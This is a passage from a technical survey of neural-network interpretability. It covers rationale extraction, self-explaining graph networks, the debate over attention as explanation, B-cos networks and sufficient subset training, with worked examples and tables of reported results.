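The restriction reduced accuracy only slightly. A network that read the full text had a mean squared error of 0.0087 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a typical error of about half a star. The extractor and classifier came close to this with a small share of the words. In a second task, finding similar questions on a technical forum, about a tenth of the text gave slightly better rankings than the full body of the question (54.6 against 53.0), though the question's title gave the best rankings (60.0).

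The percentages in the table measure plausibility. The argument for faithfulness doesn't depend on them, because the classifier receives only the selected words, even if they come from the wrong sentence. The percentages also depend partly on the choice of training data. A beer's ratings for different aspects correlate strongly, so a network can partly predict the smell rating from praise of the taste. Lei and colleagues trained on subsets of reviews in which this correlation was weaker. On the full data, the network might well have selected words about the wrong aspect, and the explanation would have been faithful but implausible.

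Later researchers tried to avoid the noisy training. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019) makes the selection differentiable, and its network predicted the beer ratings with lower error. Jain and colleagues dropped joint training. In their method, FRESH, a first network learns to classify full texts, and its attention weights or gradients give every word a score. FRESH keeps the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring continuous passage, between 10% and 30% of the text depending on the dataset. A separate classifier then learns and predicts from these excerpts alone. FRESH predicted better than the jointly trained versions.

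The scores in FRESH don't have to describe the first network faithfully, since the explanation concerns only the final classifier. This makes the method flexible, but the guarantee is narrow because the user learns which words the classifier received but not why the extractor chose them.

### Selecting any kind of feature

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, extend the idea to features of any kind. For each input, their method, L2X, looks for the k features that are most informative about the output:

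maximise I(X_S; Y), where S contains k features.

The mutual information I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is too hard to compute directly, so L2X trains a second network to predict Y from the selected features. The better this network predicts, the higher the guaranteed minimum for the mutual information, so the extractor and the predicting network can share one loss. To obtain usable gradients, L2X replaces the yes-or-no choices during training with random weights, most of them close to 0 or 1 (the Gumbel-softmax trick). After training, it picks the k features with the highest scores.

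Chen and colleagues designed L2X as a post-hoc method, in which Y is the output of an already trained network. When that network received only the ten words L2X selected from a film review, it reached the same verdict as on the full review in over 90% of cases. The reviews averaged 231 words. For images of the digits 3 and 8, four of 49 patches were enough in 95.8% of cases. If Y is instead the true label and the second network makes the prediction, the same method produces a self-explaining network. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand therefore count L2X among the intrinsically explainable models in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024).

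A fixed k is awkward when one applicant's case turns on a single fact and another's on five. Yoon, Jordon and Schaar, in *INVASE*, let the number vary. Their extractor computes a probability for each feature and then samples a hard selection S, as in Lei and colleagues' method. They also train a baseline network on the full input, and the extractor learns from the quantity

(classifier's loss on the selected features) − (baseline's loss on all features) + λ|S|,

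where |S| is the number of selected features. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which compares many explanation methods, notes that the baseline serves mainly to reduce the noise in training. Suppose that the classifier's loss is 0.32 for an easy applicant and 0.92 for one whose behaviour nobody could have predicted. Without a baseline, the extractor would learn to avoid whatever it had selected for the difficult applicant. If the baseline's losses are 0.30 and 0.90, the difference is 0.02 in both cases, and the extractor correctly learns that both selections were nearly as good as the full input.

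The classifier also needs a way to represent a missing feature. L2X sets unselected features to zero, but zero can be a real value. If an applicant has no late payments, the classifier cannot distinguish that zero from an unselected feature. Oosterhuis and colleagues use a separate symbol for unselected features. The input then shows exactly which features the extractor chose, and that choice can signal the answer by itself. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) examines this problem, called label encoding.

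### Selecting part of a graph

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A graph neural network repeatedly updates each node's representation using those of its neighbours, then pools the representations to classify the whole graph. The survey *Graph Learning* (2025) describes the general form of self-explaining graph networks as extracting a subgraph and then predicting from it. *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes an extractor that gives each node or edge a score between 0 and 1. The explanation is the subgraph made up of the nodes or edges that score above a threshold, or of the k that score highest.

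An influential example is GSAT, which Miao, Liu and Li (2022) introduced in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*. A graph network computes a representation for every node, and a small network turns the representations of each edge's two nodes into a probability p. During training, GSAT keeps each edge with probability p, and the same graph network predicts the label from the thinned graph.

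Miao and colleagues do not penalise the size of the selected subgraph, because relevant parts vary too much. A single chlorine atom can make a molecule less soluble, and so can a group of ten carbon atoms. They limit information instead, by maximising

I(G_S; Y) − β I(G_S; G),

where G is the graph, G_S is the thinned graph, Y is the label and β sets the strength of the limit. In practice, the second term becomes a penalty on each edge:

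p log(p/r) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − r)).

The constant r is normally 0.7, which makes the penalty 0 at p = 0.7, about 0.36 at p = 1 and about 1.20 at p = 0. If an edge has no bearing on the label, the penalty moves its probability to 0.7. If the edge matters, losing it in 30% of training passes hurts the predictions, and p rises towards 1 despite the penalty. The explanation consists of the edges whose probability has risen, so users have to read the scores relative to r, with a score of 0.7 meaning that the network treats the edge as unimportant.

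On Mutag, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, GSAT ranked a random bond from the known mutagenic groups above a random other bond 99.6% of the time, compared with 62.2% for the best post-hoc method in the comparison. On three real-world datasets, the same network predicted about as accurately with GSAT as without it. When Miao and colleagues replaced the random dropping with plain weighting by the probabilities throughout training, the ranking score on synthetic graphs with misleading correlations fell from 79.8% to 59.6%. Like the beer results, the ranking scores measure agreement with what people expect.

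Miao and colleagues also prove that if one subgraph determines the label, selecting it is an optimal solution. The proof assumes an invertible relation between subgraph and label, so, apart from noise, each label comes from only one subgraph. Mutag seems to violate this assumption, since two different chemical groups count as explanations for the same label. The theorem does not establish whether other selections are equally good.

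### Hard selection and soft weighting

The argument that a classifier cannot use what it never received applies only to hard selection, where each feature is either present or absent. Many networks use soft weighting, multiplying each feature by a score between 0 and 1. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) describes this as typical of self-explaining graph networks, which, after training, multiply the edges by their scores and predict from the weighted graph.

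A feature with a weight of 0.05 still reaches the classifier. Suppose an applicant has three late payments and one bankruptcy, and the extractor gives these features weights of 0.95 and 0.05. The classifier receives 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 and 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. If it multiplies the first input by 2 and the second by 1,000, late payments add 5.7 points to the risk score and the bankruptcy adds 50. The user sees weights of 0.95 and 0.05 and concludes that the decision was about late payments. Under hard selection, the second input would be zero for every applicant, so bankruptcy would add nothing to the score.

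GSAT's random dropping of edges gives some protection. An edge kept with a probability of 0.05 is absent from 95% of training passes, so the classifier can hardly learn to rely on it. But GSAT keeps unimportant edges with a probability near 0.7. If a pattern involves fifty such edges, about 35 remain in each pass, which may be enough for the classifier to recognise it. GSAT also masks only edges. Every atom keeps its attributes and is included in the final pooling, so even edge weights of zero would not hide which atoms the molecule contains.

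Turning soft scores into a subgraph also requires a cut-off, which can be hard to choose. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) reports that on one synthetic dataset GSAT's scores did not reliably separate relevant from irrelevant edges, which left no clear place for a cut-off. Miao and colleagues' tests don't reveal this problem because they use rankings, which require no cut-off. In CAL, another network, the classifier that makes the final prediction effectively receives the full graph.

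Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, measured how much a network's predictions can depend on the part of the graph outside the explanation. They studied GISST, which scores the edges and presents the highest-scoring ones as its explanation. When they gave the network only this subgraph, a correct prediction became wrong, or a wrong one correct, for 14% to 31% of graphs on average, depending on the dataset. Some of these changes may have arisen because the network rescored the edges in the smaller graph. Even so, the results suggest that the predictions also depended on the rest of the graph.

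### What the classifier uses and how it uses it

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raise a different objection, which also applies to hard selection. They point out that the network of Lei and colleagues shows which words it relies on but not how it uses them. If a lender's classifier receives an applicant's late payments and years in their present job, the user doesn't know whether a long time in the job counted for or against the applicant. SENN's relevance scores at least offer an answer, because they have a sign and a size.

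One reply is that the design does not require a complex classifier. Lei and colleagues suggest simpler ones, such as a network that averages the representations of the selected words. With a linear classifier, each selected feature would have a fixed coefficient, and the user could check the final calculation by hand. This would probably reduce accuracy where meaning depends on combinations of words, as in "not good". Another reply is that knowing what the classifier used is sometimes enough, for instance when an auditor wants to know whether it had access to a forbidden feature. SENN's account of how it uses a concept is also accurate only to the extent that its weights are locally correct.

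These replies concern the classifier, but a simple classifier makes the prediction depend more on the extractor, which has read the whole input. For example, an extractor could select late payments for male applicants and years in the job for female applicants. Gender would then affect the decision even though the classifier never receives it. Hard selection also does not guarantee sufficiency, because if everything outside the selected part changes, the extractor may select something else and the prediction may change. Bassan, Eliav and Gur therefore train for sufficiency directly.

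## The view that an explanation module is one more learned function

An extractor that selects words and a network that computes relevance scores are both trained on whether the final prediction is right. Sceptics argue that this training does not make the selected words or the scores a good description of how the model reaches its prediction. When the prediction is a weighted sum, many different explanations fit the same prediction.

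### One prediction, many sets of weights

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept the sceptics' premise when they say that unconstrained weights θ(x) leave a model no more interpretable than any deep network. To see why, take any network with output F(x) and any list of concepts h(x) whose values are not all zero, and set

θ(x) = F(x) h(x) / ‖h(x)‖², where ‖h(x)‖² = h₁(x)² + … + hₖ(x)².

The weighted sum then reproduces the output exactly:

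θ(x)ᵀh(x) = F(x) ‖h(x)‖² / ‖h(x)‖² = F(x).

A network could compute F(x) first, derive these weights from it, and multiply them by the concepts to get F(x) back. The weights would be part of the calculation but would contain no information about how the network arrived at F(x). Each concept would get a share of the output proportional to the square of its value.

Suppose a lender's network gives a risk score of 6 to an applicant with one bankruptcy and two late payments, so that h = (1, 2) and ‖h‖² = 5. The formula gives weights of 1.2 and 2.4, so the late payments account for 4.8 of the 6 points. The formula would attribute the same 80% of the score to late payments even if F ignored them.

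Other weights reproduce the score just as well:

| Weights (bankruptcy, late payments) | Contributions | Apparent reason for the score | Expected effect of one late payment fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 2.4) | 1.2 + 4.8 | Both count against the applicant, mainly the late payments | −2.4 |
| (6, 0) | 6 + 0 | Only the bankruptcy matters | 0 |
| (−4, 5) | −4 + 10 | The bankruptcy counts in the applicant's favour | −5 |

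Three networks could match on every applicant's score and still produce these three explanations for this applicant. One fewer late payment would change the score by the same amount in all three networks, so at most one of the expected effects can be right.

Adding a list of numbers v to a solution gives another solution if v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ = 0. Here, v can be any multiple of (2, −1). Adding 2.4 times (2, −1) to (1.2, 2.4) gives (6, 0), and subtracting 2.6 times (2, −1) gives (−4, 5). With k concepts, the weights can vary in k − 1 independent directions without changing the output.

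Linear regression normally avoids this problem because a single list of coefficients has to fit every applicant, so ten thousand applicants supply ten thousand equations for a handful of unknowns. When θ depends on x, each applicant adds k unknowns but only one equation. In practice the weights can't vary quite that freely, since the same parameters compute them for everyone, but a large network can come close. The prediction loss depends only on the sum, so it doesn't directly favor one set of weights over another that produces the same sum.

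The design guarantees that the contributions add up to the output, but not that the split among the concepts is informative. Support for the second claim has to come from a further constraint or from evidence. SENN's stability penalty is one such constraint, since it pulls the weights towards the network's slopes.

The algebra shows only that misleading weights are possible. In one actual case, Lobet and Chiaromonte trained a triangle detector with a simple decoder, and its weights had the right total but were in odd places. Much more evidence comes from attention, because by 2019 most neural networks for text used it and many papers presented its weights as explanations.

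### Attention weights that researchers can change

In the text networks of that period, an encoder turns each word into a representation rₜ, a list of numbers. The attention layer gives each position a weight αₜ, and the network predicts from the weighted sum Σ αₜrₜ. This sum is close to the form of SENN, with representations in place of concepts.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both ideas on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Most of their networks had a recurrent encoder that read the text in both directions.

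Jain and Wallace compared attention with the size of the gradient for each word using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDb film reviews, τ averaged 0.37. On a task of distinguishing hockey posts from baseball posts, it was about 0.1. Importance scores from deleting one word at a time agreed similarly weakly with attention, but generally agreed better with gradients. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent encoder with one that processes each word separately, the agreement between attention and gradients on IMDb rose to about 0.65. This suggests that much of the disagreement arises because the recurrent encoder moves information between positions.

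To test whether different weights change the prediction, they kept the trained network and its representations fixed and altered only the weights. They shuffled the weights of each text 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For each text, they also searched for the weights furthest from the originals that changed the predicted probabilities by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured this distance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 to about 0.69.

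For many texts, the search found alternative weights that were almost as far from the original weights as possible. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", yet the network's output was 0.01 both times. Shuffling the weights for that review changed the output by a median of 0.006. The clearest exception was detecting diabetes from hospital notes. For patients whom the network classified as diabetic, changing the weights changed the output, probably because the evidence is in a few specific words.

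In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used a less demanding standard, asking only whether the weights rank the representations entering the attention layer by importance to the prediction, regardless of how the encoder produced them. They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others and checked whether the predicted class changed, then did the same with a randomly chosen weight. In a network that attends to sentences, neither removal changed the predicted class for 84% to 90% of the documents, depending on the dataset. When only one removal changed it, it was usually the removal of the highest weight.

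Serrano and Smith then removed representations one by one until the decision changed. Removing them in order of attention often took fewer steps than removing them in random order, but ordering them by gradient often took fewer still. In 10 of 16 networks with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals for more than half of the documents. They concluded that attention is only a noisy predictor of importance.

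### The defence of attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had given themselves too much freedom in choosing alternative attention weights. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network combines their representations into one number using one weight per token, so unsurprisingly, many sets of weights give the same result. Normally, the attention layer computes these weights and is trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace instead chose new weights separately for each text, so they did not show a network that would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that attention offers *an* explanation, and that finding a second one does not make it false.

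Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed several tests that keep the link between the attention weights and the rest of the network, or measure how much the weights matter. One test replaces the learned weights with equal weights. This barely affected the results on two news datasets, so changing the weights there proves little, and they dropped both datasets. They also trained eight copies of the ordinary network from different random starting points to see how much attention varies from that alone. For patients without diabetes, it varied so much between copies that Jain and Wallace's altered weights looked less remarkable.

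Their most important test trains a complete second network, the adversary, to imitate the original's predictions while using different attention. Its loss for each text is

(difference between the two predictions) − λ × (difference between the two sets of attention weights).

The adversary has to produce all its weights with one attention layer, so it cannot choose them separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave the weights to a simple network that processes every word without its context, to test whether a set of weights points to informative words. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and reach 1 for perfect classification. The adversary in the table was trained with λ = 0.001.

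| | Diabetes | Anemia | SST (film sentences) | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Same design with equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Adversary | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Distance between the adversary's attention and the original (at most 0.69) | 0.646 | 0.576 | 0.623 | 0.615 |
| Simple network with the original weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
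| Simple network with the adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On IMDb, the adversary matches the original's accuracy with attention that is almost as different as possible. On the diabetes data it loses accuracy, though a milder adversary keeps a score of 0.775 at a distance of 0.409. Wiegreffe and Pinter emphasise the last two rows, where the original weights help the simple network much more than the adversary's weights do on three of the four datasets. The model has therefore evidently learned something real about which words matter during ordinary training.

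That result is good evidence that attention is not arbitrary. It is weaker evidence that attention describes the recurrent network's own calculation, because the simple network has no encoder that could move information between positions. The IMDb adversary supports the sceptics' general point. Its weights take part in every prediction and its predictions are excellent, but the words at the highest-weighted positions are a poor guide to the review's sentiment. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that such networks exist and should make anyone cautious about looking to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation". They also found the comparison with gradients convincing.

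*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, a 2022 follow-up, reports that the same adversarial training did not produce clearly different attention weights on question answering or sentence inference. These tasks may constrain the weights more than yes-or-no classification does, although other weights could still exist that this training method failed to find.

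### The same question for transformers

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proves the observation about alternative weights for transformers, the design behind today's language models. Each transformer layer has many attention units called heads. A head's output can be written as AT, where A holds the attention weights and T holds one row of numbers for each token. The rows of T span at most as many dimensions as the head has. If the text has more tokens than that, some weighted sums of the rows equal zero even though their coefficients are not all zero, and adding those coefficients to the attention weights leaves the output unchanged.

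Brunner and colleagues prove that this remains true when the new weights must be positive and sum to one, as attention weights must. An attention head in BERT, a widely used language model, has 64 dimensions. For a 128-token text, the weights at each position can therefore move in at least 128 − 64 − 1 = 63 independent directions without changing the prediction.

One proposal is to remove the part of the attention weights that cancels out and read only the rest, which is called effective attention. This changes some earlier interpretations. In BERT's middle layers, raw attention peaks at the marker that separates two sentences, but the peak disappears in effective attention, so it had no influence on the output. However, effective weights can be negative, which makes them harder to read as shares. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes an "efficient" version that is also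 unique and has positive weights that sum to one.

*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that alternative attention weights should count only if the head's own calculation could have produced them. This builds Wiegreffe and Pinter's earlier point into a definition. But even if the weights were unique, that would not settle what they mean, because the representations they multiply already mix information from many tokens.

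Many researchers have since moved from reading attention weights to switching off whole heads and measuring the effect. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) review the history of the dispute and report that most of BERT's 144 heads contribute little to performance, and that heads with high average attention weights are not always the important ones. They regard attention maps as a useful source of hypotheses that need causal tests. But if two heads do the same job, these tests make both look unimportant, because removing either one has little effect.

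### Weights that come from the predicting layers

Supporters of built-in explanations can answer the algebraic objection by removing the module that has so much freedom. In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) criticise extractors because opaque neural networks both select the words and use them. They also note that penalties in the training loss do not guarantee better explanations, and they prefer a structural solution, B-cos networks, in which the layers that make the prediction also supply the weights.

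*B-cos Networks* (2022) introduced the design, and Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) extended it to modern image classifiers in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues built FaCT from the same units. Each unit multiplies a linear output, ŵᵀx, by |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1), where the weight vector ŵ has length one.

With B = 1 the unit is linear, and a larger B suppresses badly aligned inputs more strongly.

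With ŵ = (1, 0) and B = 2, consider the input (3, 4), which has length 5. The linear part is 3 and the cosine is 3/5, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The input (5, 0) has the same length but points in the same direction as the weights, so the output is 5, the largest possible for an input of that length.

If the cosine factor counts as part of the weights, the input-dependent weights here are 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0.6, 0). As in FaCT, the matrices of all L layers then multiply into one:

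f(x) = W_L(a_L) … W₂(a₂) W₁(x) x = W(x)x,

where a₂ to a_L are the inputs to the later layers. Multiplying each input by its entry in the row of W(x) for a given class gives the contributions, and they add up exactly to the score for that class. The matrix takes in every layer, including any attention layers, so it accounts for the mixing of information that an attention map leaves out.

For each input, a standard network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, can also be summarized exactly by a matrix plus a constant. The constant is not credited to any part of the input, which is why B-cos networks have no such terms. But Böhle and colleagues point out that even an accurate matrix from a ReLU network is usually hard to interpret and does poorly in tests of explanations.

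The case for B-cos therefore rests on alignment as well as the exact sum. A unit reaches its maximum output only when its weights point in the same direction as its input, and the network reaches its maximum only if every unit does. Training rewards a high score for the correct class, so it pushes the weights towards patterns typical of that class. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, argue that this alignment gives the contributions meaning "beyond formal exactness".

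### Results with B-cos networks

The alignment lowers accuracy somewhat in most cases. On CIFAR-10, the version of Böhle and colleagues' network with two B-cos units per neuron was 93.8% accurate with B = 1.25, 93.2% with B = 2 and 92.4% with B = 2.5. A comparable ordinary network reached 93.0%. Their best ImageNet models exceeded 80%.

The B-cos researchers tested the explanations by arranging images of different classes in a grid and measuring how much of the positive contribution to a class fell on the image of that class. The results improved as B increased, and B-cos contributions did better than post-hoc methods on every architecture they tested. The right answer is known in this test, at least if the network treats each image in the grid as it would on its own.

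Early B-cos networks had to be trained from scratch. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) showed in *B-cosification* that converting a trained network and fine-tuning it takes a fraction of the compute. Their converted networks were about as interpretable as B-cos networks trained from scratch, and many were more accurate. They also converted CLIP.

Wang and colleagues converted BERT and two related language models into B-cos versions. BERT's accuracy fell by about one percentage point or less on news topics and hate speech, and by 4.2 points on IMDb. They then measured comprehensiveness by masking the tokens that each explanation ranked highest. The figures below all come from the same B-cos version of BERT, so they differ only in the explanation method.

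| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | News topics | IMDb | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 33.5 | 32.9 | 39.3 |
| Gradient times input | 26.9 | 61.7 | 44.9 |
| LIME | 58.0 | 70.1 | 40.8 |
| B-cos contributions | 64.2 | 75.3 | 59.7 |

The B-cos contributions score best in every column, and they also did best when Wang and colleagues kept only the highest-ranked tokens. Their advantage over LIME is modest on two of the three datasets, but the results are direct evidence that the contributions track what the network depends on. Showing that the contributions sum exactly to the output would not be enough to establish this.

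Groß and colleagues applied the design to graphs. They measured the overlap between the nodes with the largest contributions and the nodes that determine the label, where 1 means the two sets are identical. Their networks scored 0.84, 0.96 and 0.91 on three datasets. The best of the other methods, which included GSAT and two post-hoc methods, scored 0.57, 0.83 and 0.63. On two real-world sets of molecules, the F1 score fell from 0.80 to 0.72 and from 0.79 to 0.73. They acknowledge that the overlap measures plausibility, and they infer faithfulness from the exact sum, which is the inference that sceptics reject.

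### What an exact summary leaves open

In a B-cos network, training can change W(x) only by changing the layers that make the prediction. This removes most of the freedom in the (1.2, 2.4) and (6, 0) example, where training could change the weights without changing the output.

However, the matrix W(x) still changes with the input. *SIC* (2025), which presents an image classifier built on B-cos layers, states that its explanations of individual predictions treat W(x) as fixed.

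In the single-unit example from before, the input vector (3, 4) gives weights of (0.6, 0), so the second input contributes nothing to the output of 1.8. But changing the second input from 4 to 0 lines the input vector up with the weights and raises the output by 1.2, to 3. The explanation doesn't show this effect because the second input acts only through the cosine, which the explanation includes in the weight on the first input.

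A different split is equally exact. The slopes of this unit at (3, 4) are 0.984 and −0.288. Multiplied by the inputs, they give contributions of 2.952 and −1.152, which also add up to 1.8. The same is true of any network made only of B-cos units, because doubling the input doubles the output. For smooth functions with this kind of proportionality, the slopes times the inputs always sum to the output. The choice between the two splits therefore can't be based on exactness. In this example, the slopes at least show that increasing the second input lowers the output.

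Alignment reduces the problem. When a unit's input points in exactly the same direction as its weights, the slopes and the input-dependent weights are the same, so training that improves alignment should also bring them closer together. Perfect alignment throughout a network is impossible in practice because the units in a layer receive the same input but have different weights. Finding out how much the slopes and the input-dependent weights differ in a trained network requires measurement.

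Graphs add a further complication because the connections between nodes affect the output only through W. In one of Groß and colleagues' datasets, the label depends partly on the positions of two halogen atoms on a carbon ring, which only the pattern of bonds shows. The explanation divides the whole score among the atoms, so it can highlight the right ring and both halogens, but it assigns no separate score to the arrangement that distinguishes one class from another.

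## Training a network to name inputs that suffice for its prediction

A B-cos network's contributions always add up to its output, but they don't show what will happen if an input changes. Under the third view, designers train the network to meet a condition about such changes. Bassan, Eliav and Gur chose sufficiency as the condition. Their method, sufficient subset training (SST), gives a network a second output that names a small set of input features. SST trains the network to keep its prediction when all the other features change. Unlike the classifier in an extractor-classifier design, the network predicts from the whole input, so its structure doesn't guarantee that the named features are enough.

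### Three versions of sufficiency

Let x be the input and S a set of features. Write (x_S, z) for an input that takes its values from x for the features in S and from z for all the others. S is a sufficient reason if the network predicts the same class for (x_S, z) as for x. The definition has three versions, which differ in the values of z they cover:

- **Robust:** the class stays the same for every z within a distance ε of x or, in the strictest form, for every possible z.
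- **Probabilistic:** the class stays the same with probability at least 1 − δ when z comes from a chosen distribution.
- **Baseline:** the class stays the same for one fixed z, such as a black image.

Suppose a lender's network refuses anyone with a bankruptcy, and also anyone with both late payments and high debt. Each feature is 1 (present) or 0 (absent). The network refuses an applicant with all three, x = (1, 1, 1). The table shows which sets of features suffice for that refusal.

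| Features held fixed | Every possible z | Random z (each value equally likely) | Baseline (0, 0, 0) | Baseline (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | refused in 62.5% of cases | no | no |
| Late payments | no | 75% | no | yes |
| High debt | no | 75% | no | no |
| Bankruptcy | yes | 100% | yes | yes |
| Late payments and high debt | yes | 100% | yes | yes |

Late payments alone are a sufficient reason if δ is 0.25 or if the baseline applicant has high debt, but not otherwise. A user who sees only "late payments" needs to know which version of sufficiency the designer chose. The strictest version is the easiest to interpret, and it excludes some label encodings because the network cannot identify the features in S from arbitrary values.

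The last two rows show two meanings of "minimal". Late payments and high debt together form a subset-minimal reason, since neither suffices without the other. The smallest sufficient set contains only the bankruptcy, which suffices by itself.

### Two outputs and three losses

An SST network computes h₁(x), the usual class probabilities, and h₂(x), a score between 0 and 1 for every feature. The two share their hidden layers. S consists of the features whose score reaches a threshold τ, normally 0.5. During training, the network then runs a second time on the masked input (x_S, z), and the loss is

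L = L_pred + λL_faith + ξL_card.

L_pred is the ordinary classification loss. L_faith is the negative log of the probability that h₁, given the masked input, assigns to the class it predicted from the original input. L_card is the sum of the scores in h₂(x). Minimizing it keeps the set small; otherwise the network could satisfy L_faith by naming every feature.

Training chooses z according to the version of sufficiency. The baseline version sets the features outside S to the fixed values, and the probabilistic version samples their values. The robust version runs an adversarial attack that keeps the features in S unchanged and changes the others in ten small steps, each in the direction that most increases the classification loss.

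For the refused applicant in the earlier example, the baseline is (0, 0, 0) and the features are in the order bankruptcy, late payments, high debt. If h₂ gives scores of (0.3, 0.8, 0.4), S contains only late payments and the masked input is (0, 1, 0). The network might give this input a 10% probability of refusal, so L_faith = −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3, and L_card = 1.5. With scores of (0.8, 0.3, 0.2), S contains only the bankruptcy. The network might then give a 90% probability of refusal, for an L_faith of about 0.1 and an L_card of 1.3. Scores of (0.2, 0.8, 0.8) would select late payments and debt, with the same L_faith but an L_card of 1.8, so training favours selecting the bankruptcy alone.

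The network can also lower L_faith by changing its predictions to depend on the features it has already chosen, without choosing a better set. This seems to have happened on MNIST, where the set stayed at about half the pixels when Bassan, Eliav and Gur brought ξ close to zero. They believe these pixels were an arbitrary half left over from the random starting values, and that the explanation part hardly changed during training. Such an explanation can be true of the trained network, but it may not name the inputs an ordinary network would have used.

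### Why not search for the set after training?

Post-hoc methods can look for sufficient sets in any trained network. One reason Bassan, Eliav and Gur give for preferring training is that masked inputs, such as a photograph with most of its pixels replaced, look nothing like an ordinary network's training data. The network's output on them may therefore be a poor guide to whether a set suffices. SST includes such inputs in training.

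The other reason is computational. They prove that for networks with ReLU units, finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete in the baseline version, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the number of features grows. The robust version is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, because even checking one candidate set means ruling out every z that could change the prediction. Researchers believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones. The probabilistic version is NP^PP-hard, and NP^PP is also thought to lie well beyond NP.

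Even finding a nearly smallest set is hard in the worst case. With n features, it is NP-hard to guarantee a baseline or probabilistic reason within a factor slightly below n of the smallest. The full set of n features is already within a factor of n of the smallest nonempty set, so this leaves almost nothing better to guarantee. For robust reasons, the factor is slightly below √n. These theorems don't rule out methods that usually work well. SST learns to guess a small set in one forward pass, but that set may not be the smallest.

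### Results on images

In the main image experiments, Bassan, Eliav and Gur trained for robust sufficiency with ε = 0.12, so each pixel outside S could change by up to 12% of the brightness range. They compared SST with three post-hoc methods applied to ordinary networks. Anchors and SIS search for sufficient sets by testing altered inputs, and gradient search uses the network's gradients. "Passed" is the percentage of test images for which the attack failed to change the prediction, which the paper calls faithfulness.

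| | MNIST: pixels in S (%) | Passed (%) | CIFAR-10: pixels in S (%) | Passed (%) | ImageNet: pixels in S (%) | Passed (%) | ImageNet: seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 8.98 | 97.5 | 20.88 | 86.5 | 20.29 | 88.9 | 119 |
| SIS | 2.35 | 98.1 | 0.87 | 84.6 | 0.15 | 77.3 | 262 |
| Gradient search | 40.36 | 97.6 | 60.70 | 92.4 | 78.97 | 90.9 | 267 |
| SST | 1.42 | 99.3 | 12.99 | 90.4 | 0.46 | 80.9 | 0.0001 |

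SST has the best size and pass rate on MNIST. On the other datasets it compromises between the two, and its clear advantage is speed. Accuracy rose by 0.15 percentage points on MNIST but fell by 1.96 on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on ImageNet. Training on ImageNet took about 80 hours, compared with 21 for the ordinary network.

The pass rates favour SST somewhat, because its networks were trained against the same kind of attack used in the test and the ordinary networks were not. Such training tends to make predictions harder to change whichever pixels are in S. A fairer comparison would use the same network and fix an equal number of random pixels, or none.

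The MNIST explanations contain about 11 of 784 pixels. These are sufficient only in a narrow sense, because the robust test changes the other pixels only slightly, leaving the digit visible. When the researchers instead turned the other pixels black, the prediction stayed the same for only 11.8% of images, about what guessing among ten digits would achieve. They attribute this to black images being so unlike the network's training inputs. Training with a black baseline raised the pass rate on that test to 96.5%, but the explanations grew to 24% of the image.

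The condition also becomes harder to meet as the permitted changes grow. On CIFAR-10, 99.3% of the sets passed at ε = 0.01 and 68.1% passed at ε = 0.5, where accuracy also fell by 14 points. When the researchers replaced the remaining pixels with completely random values, only 16% of the sets passed, even though they contained half the image.

### Results on text

For text, Bassan, Eliav and Gur fine-tuned BERT on IMDb film reviews and on SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They replaced the words outside S with BERT's blank token in the baseline version and with random tokens in the probabilistic version.

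With the blank token, SST's sets contained 29% of the average review and passed for 98.1% of reviews. SIS's sets contained 23% of the text and passed for 97.9%, but SIS took 15 seconds per review, while SST took about a millisecond. On SNLI, SST's sets passed for 95.9% of examples and SIS's for 49.3%, though SST's sets were three times as large. Accuracy fell by less than one point on both tasks.

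With random tokens, the pass rates were about 95%, but the sets contained roughly half the text, and knowing that half of a film review was enough tells a reader little. Training for one version also doesn't reliably carry over to another. The SNLI network trained with blanks passed for only 44.8% of examples when tested with random tokens instead.

### Proving that a set suffices

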